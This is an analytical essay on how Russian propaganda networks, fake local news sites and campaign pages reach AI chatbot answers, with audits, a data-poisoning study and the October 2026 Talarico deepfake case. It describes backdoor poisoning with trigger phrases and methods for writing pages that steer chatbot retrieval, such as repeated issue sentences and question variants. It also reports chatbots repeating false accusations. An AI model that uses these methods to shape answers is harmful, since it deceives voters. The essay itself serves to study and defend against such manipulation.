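A chatbot can repeat a story that Pravda carried without having got it from Pravda. NewsGuard's percentages imply that 151 of the 450 answers repeated a falsehood, but only 56 of the 450 linked to the network, and some of those 56 debunked the claim. So at least 95 of the false answers had no visible link to Pravda. Two of the chatbots never show sources, which could account for many of the 95, and other answers may have relied on the outlets Pravda copies from. NewsGuard had also found a rate of 32 percent in 2024, when it tested stories by John Mark Dougan,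 an American propagandist in Moscow who ran his own fake local news sites. The similar result suggests that the one-third figure reflects how chatbots handled false stories in general as much as anything specific to Pravda.

NewsGuard wrote that the network's 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems," but its audit found links to only 92 of them.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found a much lower rate. On April 22, 2025, the researchers tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 with 13 prompts. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known falsehoods that reputable media had debunked, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories full of specific names and places. The researchers entered every prompt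 in English, four times per chatbot from Manchester and four times from Bern, because a chatbot's answers to the same question can vary and search results can differ by location.

Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5 percent, supported the false claim. Gemini did worst, at 13.5 percent. Thirty-four answers, or 8 percent, linked to Pravda sites. Nearly all of these came from Copilot, and only four used the link to support a falsehood. Of the other 30, about a third still treated Pravda as one side in a set of "conflicting reports", and only one told the reader that the site was a source of disinformation.

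### How prompt choice produces the gap

Because NewsGuard used equal numbers of its three prompt types, its overall rate is the average of the rates for each type:

(innocent + leading + malign) / 3 = 33.55%

Suppose the chatbots repeated a false story for 5 percent of innocent prompts, the same rate as in the later study. The other two types, questions that presuppose the falsehood and requests to write misinformation, would then need to average about 48 percent to produce NewsGuard's overall figure of 33 percent. That is plausible, so the rate for a neutral user could be the same in both studies even though they reported 33 and 5 percent. NewsGuard published no breakdown by prompt type, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened.

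Alyukov and colleagues' choice of prompts lowered the rate they found. Nearly a quarter of the answers they studied concerned claims that the press had already debunked, which a chatbot can easily find corrections for. They probably did not test malign prompts either, since the questions NewsGuard printed in its report are innocent or leading.

Prompts cannot explain the whole difference, however. NewsGuard's five prompts produced 160 answers in the second study, and even if these had included all 21 false answers, the rate would have been only 13 percent. Scoring probably explains part of the rest. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. NewsGuard also tested six more chatbots than they did, and the companies had almost seven weeks after its report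 to fix the failures it described.

Both teams started from stories they knew the network had published, so neither percentage estimates how often an ordinary user will meet Russian propaganda. NewsGuard's figure better reflects what happens when people already believe a rumour or want a chatbot's help spreading one. The lower figure is closer to what a sceptical person would see, though five of the 13 prompts behind it were so obscure that few people would ever type them.

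### Does a data void rule out grooming?

All 34 answers that linked to Pravda came from NewsGuard's specific questions or the equally specific ones that Alyukov and colleagues wrote. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced no such links. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite the network when they find little else on a topic (a "data void"), and that successful grooming would have produced links across all types of question.

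The pattern is good evidence of when Pravda pages appear in chatbots' answers, but weaker evidence of why the pages exist. A deliberate attempt to groom chatbots would also succeed mostly where there were few competing sources. Alyukov and colleagues concede that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does so, since it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. However, a network that republishes millions of articles will fill many data voids even if it doesn't target them.

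False stories can also reach a data void without an aggregator. Lawfare describes how stories from Storm-1516, another Russian operation, spread through fringe outlets until AI systems repeat them, and it distinguishes this from deliberate grooming. A reader could not tell from a chatbot's answer alone which had happened.

The study provides little evidence about training because it examined which pages chatbots cited, using consumer products that could search the web. It also cannot fully rule out that the chatbots invented some of the false answers. However, it found no made-up links, and several chatbots repeated the same falsehoods, which would be unlikely if each had invented them independently.

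### What has entered the training data

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers build their training data, held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site provides a directory of its pages, which makes it easy for Common Crawl's software to find new articles. Legitimate publishers provide such directories too, so this doesn't prove an intention to reach AI developers. Each monthly edition of the archive has about two billion pages, so even if one edition contained all 40,000, they would make up about 0.002 percent of it.

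Finding an article in the archive does not show that a model learned from it. Developers filter the archive and remove duplicates, which could eliminate much of what the network publishes, since many of its sites carry identical text. To test what survives this filtering, DFRLab gave Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it could continue word for word. The model almost perfectly continued a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model could not reproduce anything from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though nearly 10,000 of the site's pages had been archived.

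The test could not settle the question for Pravda because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the network's articles appeared. Memorised text also does not necessarily determine what a model tells its users. A model can complete the RT article from its first sentence and still reject the story when asked whether it is true. DFRLab predicted that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew" future answers, but nobody has yet tested this.

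TildeOpen's developers did not wait for proof that the network poisons chatbots. They removed its domains, along with other sites under EU sanctions, from the training data for their open language model, which is designed to treat languages more equally. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), no other developer was known to have filtered state propaganda in this way. NewsGuard warns that blocking Pravda would not block the original Russian sources, which is a serious limit if the aim is to keep out the stories as well as the sites.

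### What 250 documents can do

Many warnings about Pravda cite an experiment that suggests an attacker needs very few documents to poison a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, among others, examined whether an attacker has to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data or only a fixed number of documents. The difference matters for large models because they learn from so much text that even a tiny percentage would be hard to supply.

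They trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a short trigger phrase and then random gibberish. They wanted to implant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger phrase is present.

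To measure success, the researchers let each model continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote. For a text of N fragments, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to fragment i, considering the fragments before it. Sensible prose has low perplexity and gibberish has high perplexity. The researchers regarded a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while the models wrote normally without it. One hundred documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training text.

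According to DFRLab, this shows that 250 documents can "compromise the answers" of very large models. That is true only when the prompt contains the trigger, so it does not follow that 250 articles about biological laboratories would change a model's answers on that subject.

The main difference is competition. The trigger was a phrase for which clean documents taught the model nothing else, so adding more of them did little to dilute the lesson. A question about the war in Ukraine uses common words that appear in a huge number of accurate documents. A very crude way to picture this is to count only the documents that bear on the prompt:

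poisoned share = poisoned / (poisoned + accurate)

For the trigger, the share is 250 / (250 + 0), or 100 percent, no matter how large the rest of the training data is. It is about 1 percent for a subject with 25,000 accurate articles and 96 percent for a local candidate with ten. These shares do not predict error rates, because language models do not learn by counting documents. But they show why an attack that works on a secret phrase may fail on a famous war, and why an obscure subject could be more vulnerable.

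The attack is also hard to use against voters, who would have to type the trigger themselves. Further training can weaken it. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the trigger gradually became less reliable as they continued training the model on clean text. They did not test whether planted articles could make a model present false claims as true.

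### State media and the language of the question

The best evidence that propaganda in training data can change a model's political answers comes from China. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) combines six studies. The researchers first searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, and found that 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

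The team then gave Llama-2-13b, an older open model from Meta, extra training on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80 percent of comparisons. If the training had no effect, the figure would be around 50 percent. The change carried over into other languages, mostly those with similar writing systems. Unlike in the gibberish experiment, the training changed answers to normal questions without any trigger.

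Commercial models showed a matching pattern. Nine human judges compared answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions, and 75.3 percent of the time they rated the answer in Chinese as more favourable than the one in English. Across 37 countries, models were more positive about a government in the country's main language when the country's press was less free. The researchers acknowledge in an article for Good Authority that no single study proves the whole argument. The comparison between countries is only a correlation, and companies do not disclose what they train their models on. The team ran the original tests in 2023 and 2024 and found broadly the same pattern when it repeated them on current models.

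These results make grooming through training data more credible, but Pravda is in a weaker position than the Chinese state. A government that controls its country's media can also keep opposing accounts out, so models have fewer of them to learn from in that language. Pravda can only add articles to the English-language web, though it might do better in a small language with few news outlets. Waight and colleagues also measured favourable tone, and a model can become more favourable to a government without presenting an invented event as fact. Their extra training was concentrated, whereas a developer would mix Pravda's articles with billions of other pages.

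A model's language and origin do not reliably predict its politics. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested open models adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users. On questions in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly. They conclude that the training texts, the languages covered and the format of the prompt mattered more than which community the model was adapted for. These results are a reason to test each language separately and not to assume that a Ukrainian or Baltic chatbot is safe. NewsGuard's published examples and all the prompts used by Alyukov and colleagues were in English.

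### The August 2026 experiment

Chatbots have done better in more recent tests. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reporters worked with NewsGuard in August 2026 on 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The stories had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so the chatbots would have had to rely mostly on web searches. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot and Google's AI summary rejected the premise.

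On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time, compared with 48 percent in NewsGuard's 2025 audit. Some of that improvement may be real, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The new experiment used different stories, and its questions were built on a false premise, whereas a third of NewsGuard's prompts were deliberate attempts to get misinformation.

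NPR also compared how often AI and ordinary search failed to challenge the falsehood at all. Chatbots failed less often than lists of links, but AI search summaries failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of theirs, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Many people read these summaries without choosing to use AI, so they may be more exposed to the falsehoods than the chatbots' good results suggest.

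The comparison gave links an advantage, because a search page failed only if all the relevant links on it offered false information, while an AI answer had to challenge the story in its own words. This makes the chatbots' lead more impressive and the summaries' poor result somewhat less bad.

Google objected that many of the "failed" responses provided useful context and links, and that such questions are rare. The first point is fair for readers who open the links. On the second, the experiment did not measure how often people get false answers in normal use, but Pew's October survey found that checking a rumour is a common reason to ask a chatbot about an election. Google said it had already updated some of the answers, and Microsoft's Bing no longer shows a summary for the failed queries that NPR sent to the company. Such fixes help only with stories that are already known.

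### Intent, exposure and effect

The network has become larger and easier for software to read. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) reports that its operators launched new sites before the European Parliament elections of June 2024 and the Georgian election that October, then moved much of the network under one parent domain, with 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions. DFRLab says that the network's output has kept growing, and NPR reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site now publishes more with the help of generative AI. Because the subdomains share a parent domain, one rule can block them all, but citations on other sites are harder to block. DFRLab and CheckFirst found Wikipedia articles that cited Pravda sites, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, and language models are trained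 on Wikipedia.

The most direct statement of intent comes from Dougan, who told a conference in Moscow in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI." His remark shows that a propagandist whose stories Pravda republishes had the idea, but not that TigerWeb built the network for that purpose, and no one has published instructions or internal documents from its operators. The network's output may also serve to justify its funding. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Russian influence campaigns often exaggerate their reach to justify their budgets, and an enormous number of articles would look good in a progress report even if no person or machine paid attention to them. It is still reasonable to infer that grooming was at least part of the motive.

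Several teams have found Pravda links in chatbots' answers, so chatbots are certainly exposed to the network through retrieval. How often ordinary users see these links is unknown, and only the companies have the records to find out. Links appeared in 12 percent of answers in NewsGuard's audit and 8 percent in the later study, but researchers designed those questions around the network's stories. De la Fuente and colleagues asked chatbots about voting rules and found no tendency to cite partisan sites. Models whose developers use Common Crawl without much filtering have probably also been exposed to the network through training, but no one has traced a false answer to that exposure.

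There is even less evidence that the network affects elections. The stories in these tests are mostly about wars and foreign leaders, and none of the researchers' published examples gives a false voting deadline or polling place. Nobody has measured whether people who read the answers believed them or voted differently as a result. Publishing masses of copied articles seems a poor way to change what chatbots say about subjects that thousands of reporters cover, but a single new story about a lesser-known candidate would compete with much less other coverage.

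## The fabricated Talarico accusation of October 2026

In October 2026, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated a false story about a Senate candidate less than a day after it appeared. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted two videos of a man who claimed that the Democratic nominee, James Talarico, had sexually assaulted him when he was a pupil in 2012. Talarico had taught at the San Antonio school mentioned in the post, but the accusation was false. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reports that the former student whose name the account used said he was not the man in the video and Talarico had never abused him. A detection tool rated both videos more than 99 percent likely to be AI-generated. Such tools make mistakes, but NDTV's *Russia-Linked AI Videos Target Midterms Candidates, Spread Disinformation* reports that Hany Farid, a Dartmouth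 College professor who studies deepfakes, also considered AI the likely source.

### From the first post to the first rebuttals

The post went up at 10:10 a.m. Texas time, calculated from its ID number, in which X encodes the time of posting. The account was a month old and had few followers, according to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). Fifteen accounts shared the post immediately, and Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign propaganda at Clemson University, identified them as bots. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings included one of the videos in new posts. Other accounts then reshared those posts in replies to politicians and journalists.

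Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, counted roughly 857,000 views of one video within 24 hours. One post eventually passed 1.3 million views, according to International Business Times UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026). Fewer people probably saw the video, since one person can watch it several times and bots can inflate the count.

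The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* gives the fullest account of what the AI tools did. Its author, Jessica Brandt, is a former director of the US intelligence community's Foreign Malign Influence Center. She places NewsGuard's test on the morning after the video appeared, "almost twenty-four hours in". Timestamps on the web pages Lead Stories saved as it worked help to reconstruct the rest of the day.

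| Texas time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, October 20, 10:10 a.m. | The account posts the videos, and 15 bots share them | Lead Stories, KPBS |
| Tuesday, about 10 p.m. | Three large accounts repost one video | KPBS |
| Wednesday morning | Three AI tools repeat the claim to NewsGuard | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Wednesday, 11:54 a.m. | The original post is still online | Lead Stories |
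| Wednesday, 1:01 p.m. | A Google News search finds no report of the claim from an established outlet | Lead Stories |
| Wednesday, 1:45 p.m. | NewsGuard's rebuttal is online | Lead Stories |
| By late Wednesday | X has suspended the original account and one large account, and the other two have deleted their posts | KPBS |
| Tuesday, October 27 | Copies still circulate, some with hundreds of shares | NDTV |

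The first rebuttal therefore appeared no later than 27 hours and 35 minutes after the accusation. NewsGuard may have published it earlier, because 1:45 p.m. is when someone saved a copy. The Google News search looked for exact phrases and could have missed reports worded differently. Even so, the AI tools probably had almost nothing reliable to find that morning.

### Storm-1516

Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, attributed the videos to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, as did Alethea and Linvill. *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), a partisan newsletter, reports that Graphika made the attribution "with high confidence". Graphika also judged that AI had probably produced the videos. Brandt links the attribution to the group's long record of fake whistleblower videos, some of them deepfakes. Linvill based his attribution on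 his finding that accounts spreading the new material had also spread earlier Storm-1516 stories. He also said the group typically films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces.

The overlap between accounts is better evidence than the style of the videos, which anyone could imitate. It is not conclusive, because one of the three large accounts had advertised for paid partnerships and might spread material for several clients. The bots are stronger evidence, because they immediately shared a post from an almost unknown account, so whoever controlled them probably knew it was coming. No US agency had publicly confirmed the attribution when the Associated Press reported on the case a week later. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had identified Russian videos in past elections, did not respond to the AP's questions.

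Linvill's team discovered the operation in late 2023, and Microsoft named it Storm-1516 in April 2024. A Bloomberg investigation, summarised in iPress' *Storm-1516 перетворила російську дезінформацію на конвеєр*, identified more than 190 fabricated stories from the group between August 2023 and March 2026. About a third concerned elections. Clemson has tied the group to the "troll factory" that targeted the 2016 US election, according to KIOS's *Fake videos from Russian propagandists aim to raise tensions* (2024).

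The Talarico videos closely followed a pattern from October 2024, when supposed former students accused Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential nominee and a former teacher, of abuse. US intelligence traced those claims to Russia within weeks, according to The Dispatch's *Claims That Tim Walz Abused Former Students Are Entirely Unsubstantiated* (2024). One video used a real former student's identity, but the AI Incident Database classes it as an impersonation made without AI. Tens of millions of Americans saw the Walz accusation, according to Mother Jones' *Putin is meddling in the midterms to help Trump* (2026).

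The group then turned away from the United States. Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026), in *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense*, counted one false claim aimed at the country in 2025, down from 11 in 2024. The group aimed 30 at France and Germany. Another Russian operation, Matryoshka, was already active in the midterms when Storm-1516 returned. Matryoshka makes videos that look like reports from CNN and other news outlets, and one of them attributed a fabricated insult about Hasidic Jews to Talarico, according to Mother Jones (2026). NewsGuard asked the AI tools only about the abuse accusation.

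### What the AI tools answered

When NewsGuard asked whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overview all repeated the false claim. The pages that the AI Overview cited did not mention it.

By Wednesday morning someone had accused Talarico, so answering the question with a flat "no" would have been wrong, while a bare "yes" would have been literally true but would have suggested a credible complaint. A good answer had to mention that the accusation came from a video by an unknown account and that nobody had confirmed it. Brandt does not quote the answers, so it is unclear whether the tools presented the abuse as fact or only as an allegation. Presenting it as an allegation would be a less serious failure, though many readers would still conclude that the abuse had happened.

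A reader who opened the AI Overview's citations would have found neither support for the claim nor a correction. The citations also make it difficult to show what caused the answer. The system may have retrieved a post from X and cited other pages, or the model may simply have repeated the claim in the question. NewsGuard could have separated these explanations by asking the same question about a candidate whom nobody had accused. If the AI Overview had confirmed that accusation too, the question would have been the cause. If the answer had included a detail found only in the fake post, such as the year 2012, that would have pointed to retrieval.

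When AFP tested the tools later, after fact-checkers had widely debunked the claim, the tools cited those fact-checkers. AFP took the change as a sign that chatbots can be inconsistent, but even a consistent system could have changed its answer, because different material was available by then.

Google told AFP that "our systems quickly updated to surface the latest reporting". Microsoft said that Copilot identified the claim as fabricated once more information was available. Both replies are plausible, but by these accounts the tools corrected their answers only after other people had published information about the claim. Although both companies had announced safeguards in September for the midterms, neither told AFP that it had changed what its tool does when a new accusation has no reliable coverage.

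### How the data void opened and closed

Brandt writes that language models "absorbed" the claim, but it was too new to be in their training data. It must have entered their answers through live retrieval or the wording of the question.

Before Tuesday morning, nobody had a reason to write that Talarico had not assaulted this pupil, because a false accusation always comes before its denial. This data void probably did little harm for the next 12 hours, because few people had seen the post and would think to ask about it. The large accounts then gave many people a reason to ask. From about 10 p.m. until NewsGuard published its rebuttal, at most about sixteen hours later, public interest was growing and reliable material was scarce.

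A search during those hours could find the accusation in the original post and its copies, along with genuine pages that used similar words, such as a Texas Tribune article from January about Talarico's years as a teacher. Such an article would score high on similarity to a question about Talarico and a student, though it neither confirms nor refutes the charge. Accurate pages could even seem to support the accusation, because the forgers had built their story around a real job at a real school. This might explain why the AI Overview's citations were irrelevant.

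The model then had to write an answer from whatever the search had returned. A journalist would have noticed that no Texas newspaper was reporting such a serious charge against a Senate candidate. A language model cannot detect that absence unless the software flags it, because missing reports add no text to its context. If the only passage about an accusation says that it happened, the most natural continuation is to repeat it.

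Fact-checks filled the information void on Wednesday afternoon. Search engines can easily match them to the question because they state the rumour in the words people use to ask about it. They also explicitly contradict the rumour, so the model no longer has to infer anything from a lack of coverage.

### What a warning, a delay or a refusal would have changed

A warning changes how the model writes the answer. Brandt wants chatbots to tell users when information is limited or thinly sourced, as many search engines do. Even without knowing that the video was fake, a tool could have said on Wednesday morning that the claim came from a month-old account and that it had found no established outlet reporting it. A warning does little harm if an accusation turns out to be true, because the accusation was still unconfirmed at the time. But the answer still spreads the allegation, and the warning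 may cast doubt on a genuine victim. People would also stop noticing warnings that appeared on every political answer.

A delay would keep new accusations against candidates out of the tool's retrieval results for a set time, or until an independent outlet had reported on them. A 24-hour delay would have expired at 10:10 a.m. on Wednesday, more than three hours before the earliest saved copy of a rebuttal, so waiting for independent reporting would have worked better in this case. If the accusation had been true, however, Texans who voted early on Wednesday might not have learned of it from these tools before voting. Newsrooms can also take weeks to check a true story and consult lawyers before publishing it.

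Refusing to answer would have prevented the tool's false answers on Wednesday morning, but a refusal that stayed in place would also have withheld the correction that evening. Users might then have gone back to X, where the video was, or to a list of links, which did worse than chatbots in NPR's August experiment. Refusal does the most harm when an accusation is true, because a tool that refuses to discuss allegations against candidates would withhold information about documented misconduct, even a criminal conviction, for the whole campaign.

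For a question like NewsGuard's, a specific warning seems the best of the three. It would have given voters the facts available on Wednesday morning and remained accurate even if the accusation had turned out to be true.

### Did the operators target chatbots?

Brandt thinks that Storm-1516 may have benefited from AI tools without deliberately targeting them. The way the story spread supports her view, since the operators made videos, used accounts with large human audiences and directed the posts at politicians and journalists. Someone trying to reach chatbots would more likely have published written articles on many websites. Storm-1516 knows how to do that, having run a large network of AI-powered sites that looked like local news outlets until mid-2025, according to Huet and colleagues. It has since imitated the sites of real outlets. No published report on the Talarico case mentions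 such a site.

The operators probably knew that chatbots might repeat the story. NewsGuard had found in 2024 that leading chatbots often repeated Storm-1516's claims. It also counts John Mark Dougan, who has spoken publicly about changing AI with Russian narratives, among the operation's participants, though Dougan told NewsGuard that he had never heard of "Storm". But even if the operators knew chatbots might repeat the story, that does not prove they planned it, and Brandt's reading remains more likely.

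Whether a false story is deliberate matters less for defending against it than it might seem. An honest mistake about a candidate could reach AI answers the same way this story did if it spread faster than reporters could check it. A filter for mass-produced websites would have missed this story because it began as a single post.

### How little a few prompts reveal

NewsGuard showed that three widely used products could fail on the same morning. That is a serious finding, but it does not say how often they failed. Suppose NewsGuard asked each tool once, and each had the same probability r of repeating the claim, independently of the others. The chance that all three would fail is then

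P(all three fail) = r³

This is 5 percent when r is about 37 percent, so the result would be surprising at lower failure rates. The calculation assumes that NewsGuard tested only these three tools and that they fail independently. But Brandt writes that "some" models repeated the claim, which suggests that others did not. The failures may not be independent, since Gemini and the AI Overview are both Google products and could draw on the same search results.

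The number of voters who saw such answers is even less certain. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, points out that a chatbot's answer leaves no public post to flag and no engagement figures to analyse. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which sells AI companies a product against this problem, but the point is correct. A rough estimate would multiply the views on X by the share that led someone to ask an AI tool and the share of answers that repeated the claim. Assuming half the answers repeated it, there would have been about 430 false answers if one view in a thousand led to a question, and about 43,000 if one in ten did. No published data favour either figure.

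The only audience anyone measured was on X, so the case provides no evidence for Brandt's argument that chatbots helped the story reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. People who asked about an abuse accusation had probably already heard of it, so the AI tools may have confirmed the story more often than they introduced it. Confirming it could still do harm, because someone who checks a rumour is more open to correction than someone who already believes it. Google and Microsoft could find out how many people checked the story this way by counting the users who asked about the accusation before the first rebuttal appeared.

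## Local news sites and campaign pages written for chatbots

On October 14, 2026, the Israeli threat intelligence firm VisionHeight reported that someone was publishing pages about American elections for chatbots to find. Candidates now do much the same openly, with help from a new branch of political consulting. Both kinds of pages take advantage of how AI systems search, so the technique alone does not distinguish honest publicity from manipulation.

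### Supposed local news in 14 states

VisionHeight's report described 37 websites in six states. A day later Nitsan Daniel, the firm's co-founder and chief technology officer, said her team had since found 460 pages in at least 14 states, according to *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026). The states are Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Michigan, Mississippi, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Texas, Virginia and Wisconsin. In at least seven of them, the sites covered at least one US House race. Other sites covered judicial posts, local offices and secretaries of state, who oversee elections in most states.

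Each state usually has five or six sites, with names such as Wolverine State Report and Peach State Bulletin. Some look like news outlets and others like opinion pages, and they cite one another, but little on them resembles journalism. The text repeats hundreds of times, with only slight changes in wording, that a candidate is "the stronger choice" for voters who care about housing, taxes or some other issue.

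That repetition is the best evidence that the operators were writing for machines. A human reader would give up after a few such sentences, but a program that matches passages to questions would find a close match for each issue. The sites also specifically allow the major US AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages), which many news organisations block. This is weaker evidence, because anyone who wants attention has a reason to let crawlers in. In February, Dewey Square found that far-right sites and sites with "very low" factual integrity were generally more open to AI tools than centre-left or highly factual ones, according to The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026).

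If all 14 states have five or six sites each, the network has 70 to 84 sites. At about six pages per site, its output is tiny next to Pravda's millions of articles. The pages can influence a chatbot's answers without entering its training data, although Johnson writes that they can "essentially train" it. When a chatbot searches the web for a race that almost nobody else has covered, a handful of pages can affect its answer.

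VisionHeight mostly studied the AI answers in Google search, but Daniel also told Johnson that the chatbot Perplexity had cited one of the sites, Tarheel State Report, as the first source for an answer. That citation proves the pages can reach voters, but it doesn't show how often they do or whether the page affected the answer.

VisionHeight does not say who runs the network. The similar names and repeated wording suggest that one operator, or at least shared software, is more likely than 14 separate local campaigns. The operator could be a campaign, a consultant or a foreign government. Daniel considers the operator's identity less important than how easily others could copy the method. She is right when it comes to defending a chatbot, but identity matters legally because Americans may praise any candidate, while foreign governments may not spend money on American elections.

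### Partisan outlets that chatbots cite as news

Fake local newspapers are older than chatbots. *Local News Hijacking* (Lepird and Carley, 2025) reviews seven cases from 2007 to 2024 in which someone created local news sites to influence a region's residents. Journalists call partisan sites of this kind "pink slime", after a cheap meat filler. According to the Tow Center for Digital Journalism's *“Pink Slime” Partisan journalism and the future of local news*, the largest American network by number of sites is Metric Media, which has ties to conservative groups and donors.

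Until recently, these outlets had to find human readers. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) describes a right-leaning site that does not disclose who owns or funds it and has spent more than $80,000 since 2021 promoting its stories on Facebook. If a chatbot cites such a site, the site reaches the chatbot's users without paying for promotion.

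A NewsGuard audit that appeared in Politico Magazine on September 25, 2026, measured how often chatbots cite partisan sites that look like local news outlets. Of 168 answers from seven chatbots, 81 (48.2 percent) cited at least one such site, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Only one of those 81 answers identified a cited site as partisan. The Politico article describes the result as "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries," as quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026).

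In June, de la Fuente and colleagues found that chatbots showed no tendency to cite partisan sites, which seems to contradict the audit. But they asked about voting rules, which official pages cover, while no government office publishes a page on which candidate has the better housing policy. NewsGuard's audit covered key races, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026). Partisan networks have the most reason to publish about those races, so the rate is probably lower for American elections as a whole.

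Citing a partisan outlet does not prove that an answer was slanted, because the outlet can report a candidate's vote correctly. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells reliability labels for news sources. However, failing to label partisan outlets is a problem even if every cited fact was correct, because readers have no reason to check what looks like a local newspaper for bias.

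### A candidate's page and a reporter's hoax

Dustin Lloyd, a 33-year-old Democrat running for Missouri's state legislature, changed what chatbots said about him without pretending to be anyone else. According to The Straits Times, when he began his campaign, chatbots gave only basic facts about him and left out his focus on small businesses. When asked whom to support in the primary, one chatbot recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, because of her focus on small businesses.

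Lloyd got a report on his AI presence from CampSight, a tool that the progressive group Run for Something Action Fund launched in June. CampSight rated his website as weak, along with his presence on Wikipedia and Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. He then published a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign site. Afterwards, the chatbots connected his personal history with his policy goals, and the one that had recommended Lakins now favoured Lloyd.

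The changed recommendation is weaker evidence than it looks, because chatbots can change their answers for no apparent reason. In tests of voting advice before Hungary's 2026 election, ChatGPT and Gemini sometimes gave materially different answers to the same information, Digital Trends reports. Suppose a chatbot recommends Lloyd with probability p each time, whatever his website contains. The chance that it picks Lakins the first time and Lloyd the second is

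(1 − p) × p

This reaches 25 percent when p is one half, so a single switch could easily be chance. The new biographical detail is more convincing evidence because it matched what Lloyd had just published. To measure the effect properly, someone would have to ask the same question many times before and after the change.

A BBC journalist showed that the method also works for nonsense by spending about 20 minutes on a blog post claiming that he was better at eating hot dogs than any other technology reporter. By the next day, Gemini, ChatGPT and AI Overviews had repeated parts of the claim in their answers, according to Digital Trends. Claude had not, so a chatbot that searches the web can avoid repeating such false claims.

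The hoax was easy to carry out because nobody else had written about the hot-dog championship. But many local candidates have barely more coverage than that, and voters do ask about them.

### Why a few pages can be enough

Local races are often data voids, partly because the campaigns may have less detailed platforms, as Erikson notes. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) reports that articles behind a paywall may rank high in an ordinary Google search but rarely appear in chatbots' answers. It also reports that chatbots are more likely to refer to local news articles than to national ones. This preference is sensible, but it benefits anyone who can make a site look local.

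A page's wording also affects how closely it matches a question. Suppose a resident of Alder County asks, "Which candidate for county commissioner is better on housing?" The local paper's report on a zoning meeting has the relevant facts but never uses the words "candidate" or "better". Another page reads, "For voters who care about housing, Rivera is the stronger choice for Alder County commissioner." This page repeats most of the question and answers it, so its similarity score will probably be higher than the report's.

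Such a sentence also makes sense by itself when software cuts a page into passages, because it contains the candidate's name, the office and the issue. A passage from an ordinary article may begin "She opposes it", which is useless if the name and the subject are in the previous passage. Lloyd's question-and-answer format has the same advantage, and WTOP reports that campaigns are adding question-and-answer pages and expanding policy notes that used to be brief.

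Repetition lets the network do this for many questions. A general profile of Rivera is somewhat similar to questions about housing, taxes and schools, but a separate sentence on each issue can match each question more closely. Chatbots often rewrite a user's question into several search queries, and a page can include those variants too. Digital Trends describes a 2026 study in which adding such variants and splitting promotional text into segments together doubled the manipulation rate of a simpler attack.

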